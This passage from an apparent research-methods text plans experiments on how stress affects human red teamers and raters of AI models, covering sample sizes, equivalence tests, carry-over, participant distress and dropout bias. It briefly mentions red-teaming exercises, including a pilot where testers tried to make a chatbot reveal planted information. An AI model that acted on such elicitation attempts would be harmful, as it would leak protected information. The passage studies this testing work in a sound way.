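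Researchers need an equivalence test to show that an effect is negligible, because a nonsignificant result isn't enough. They decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, such as 0.2, and check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. The table gives the numbers for both kinds of test, assuming ρ is 0.7 and, for equivalence, that the true effect is zero.

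| Aim | Design | For 0.2 | For 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an effect | Different people in each state | 393 per group | 1,570 per group |
| Detect an effect | Same people in both states | 118 in total | 471 in total |
| Rule out an effect that large | Different people in each state | 429 per group | 1,713 per group |
| Rule out an effect that large | Same people in both states | 129 in total | 514 in total |

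Detecting an effect size of 0.2 between just two groups would take 786 people, more than twice as many as attacked Anthropic's models in 2022. Comparing stress, anger and fear with a neutral group, with a strict correction for the three tests, would take about 2,100. These numbers would nearly triple if whole sessions of 20 people received the same induction and results within a session had a correlation of even 0.1, so researchers should run the inductions individually.

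The choice between 0.2 and 0.1 should depend on how large a shift would change a decision. If the usual success rate is 10%, a shift of 0.1 in the raters' threshold would raise the reported rate to about 12%. A company that would delay a release because of a two-point difference needs the larger experiment, at least for ratings.

### Carry-over and distress

Testing the same people twice is much cheaper than recruiting two groups, so researchers will want to do it whenever they can. However, the first session can affect the second, which is called carry-over. A week's gap should be long enough for the stress to pass, but people will remember an attack that worked, so the second session would need a model with different flaws. Half the participants would start under stress and half would not. Splitting the order this way cancels out the benefit of practice if everyone gains equally, but not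 if people who start under stress learn less or learn bad habits that they keep.

Researchers could check by comparing only people's first sessions, but with 118 participants, that comparison would have less than a 20% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. The number of participants needed also depends on how consistent people are. If ρ were 0.3 instead of 0.7, the experiment would need 275 people. The design is poorly suited to studying identity, because a woman who has heard that the study compares men with women will still know it a week later. It suits harm ratings best, because reading one set of transcripts teaches people little about the correct answers to another.

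Inducing distress also needs a justification. The stress and mood procedures are brief, and psychologists have used them for decades, but the work already upsets some red teamers. Participants should know in advance that they may feel stressed and see offensive material, and they should receive full pay if they stop. Researchers who mislead participants about what a session measures would have to tell them the truth immediately afterwards.

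Letting participants stop early can also bias the results. If the most upset people leave the stress group, those who remain will look more resilient than the original group was. Researchers should analyze data from everyone they assigned to a group, as far as the data allow, and report how many left each group.

Researchers could plant harmless flaws for red teamers to find, and so study how stress affects the search without exposing anyone to abuse. In NIST's pilot, for example, red teamers tried to make a chatbot reveal the plots of television programmes, which stood in for private or dangerous information. Researchers could not use this method to learn what happens when the output itself causes the distress, or how a rater's feelings affect her judgement of hate speech.

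Researchers can't ethically impose lasting strain on raters, so it would be better to study it by assigning relief at random. A company planning to shorten its raters' shifts could randomly choose which half changes first, then compare how the two halves score the same anchor items over the next month.
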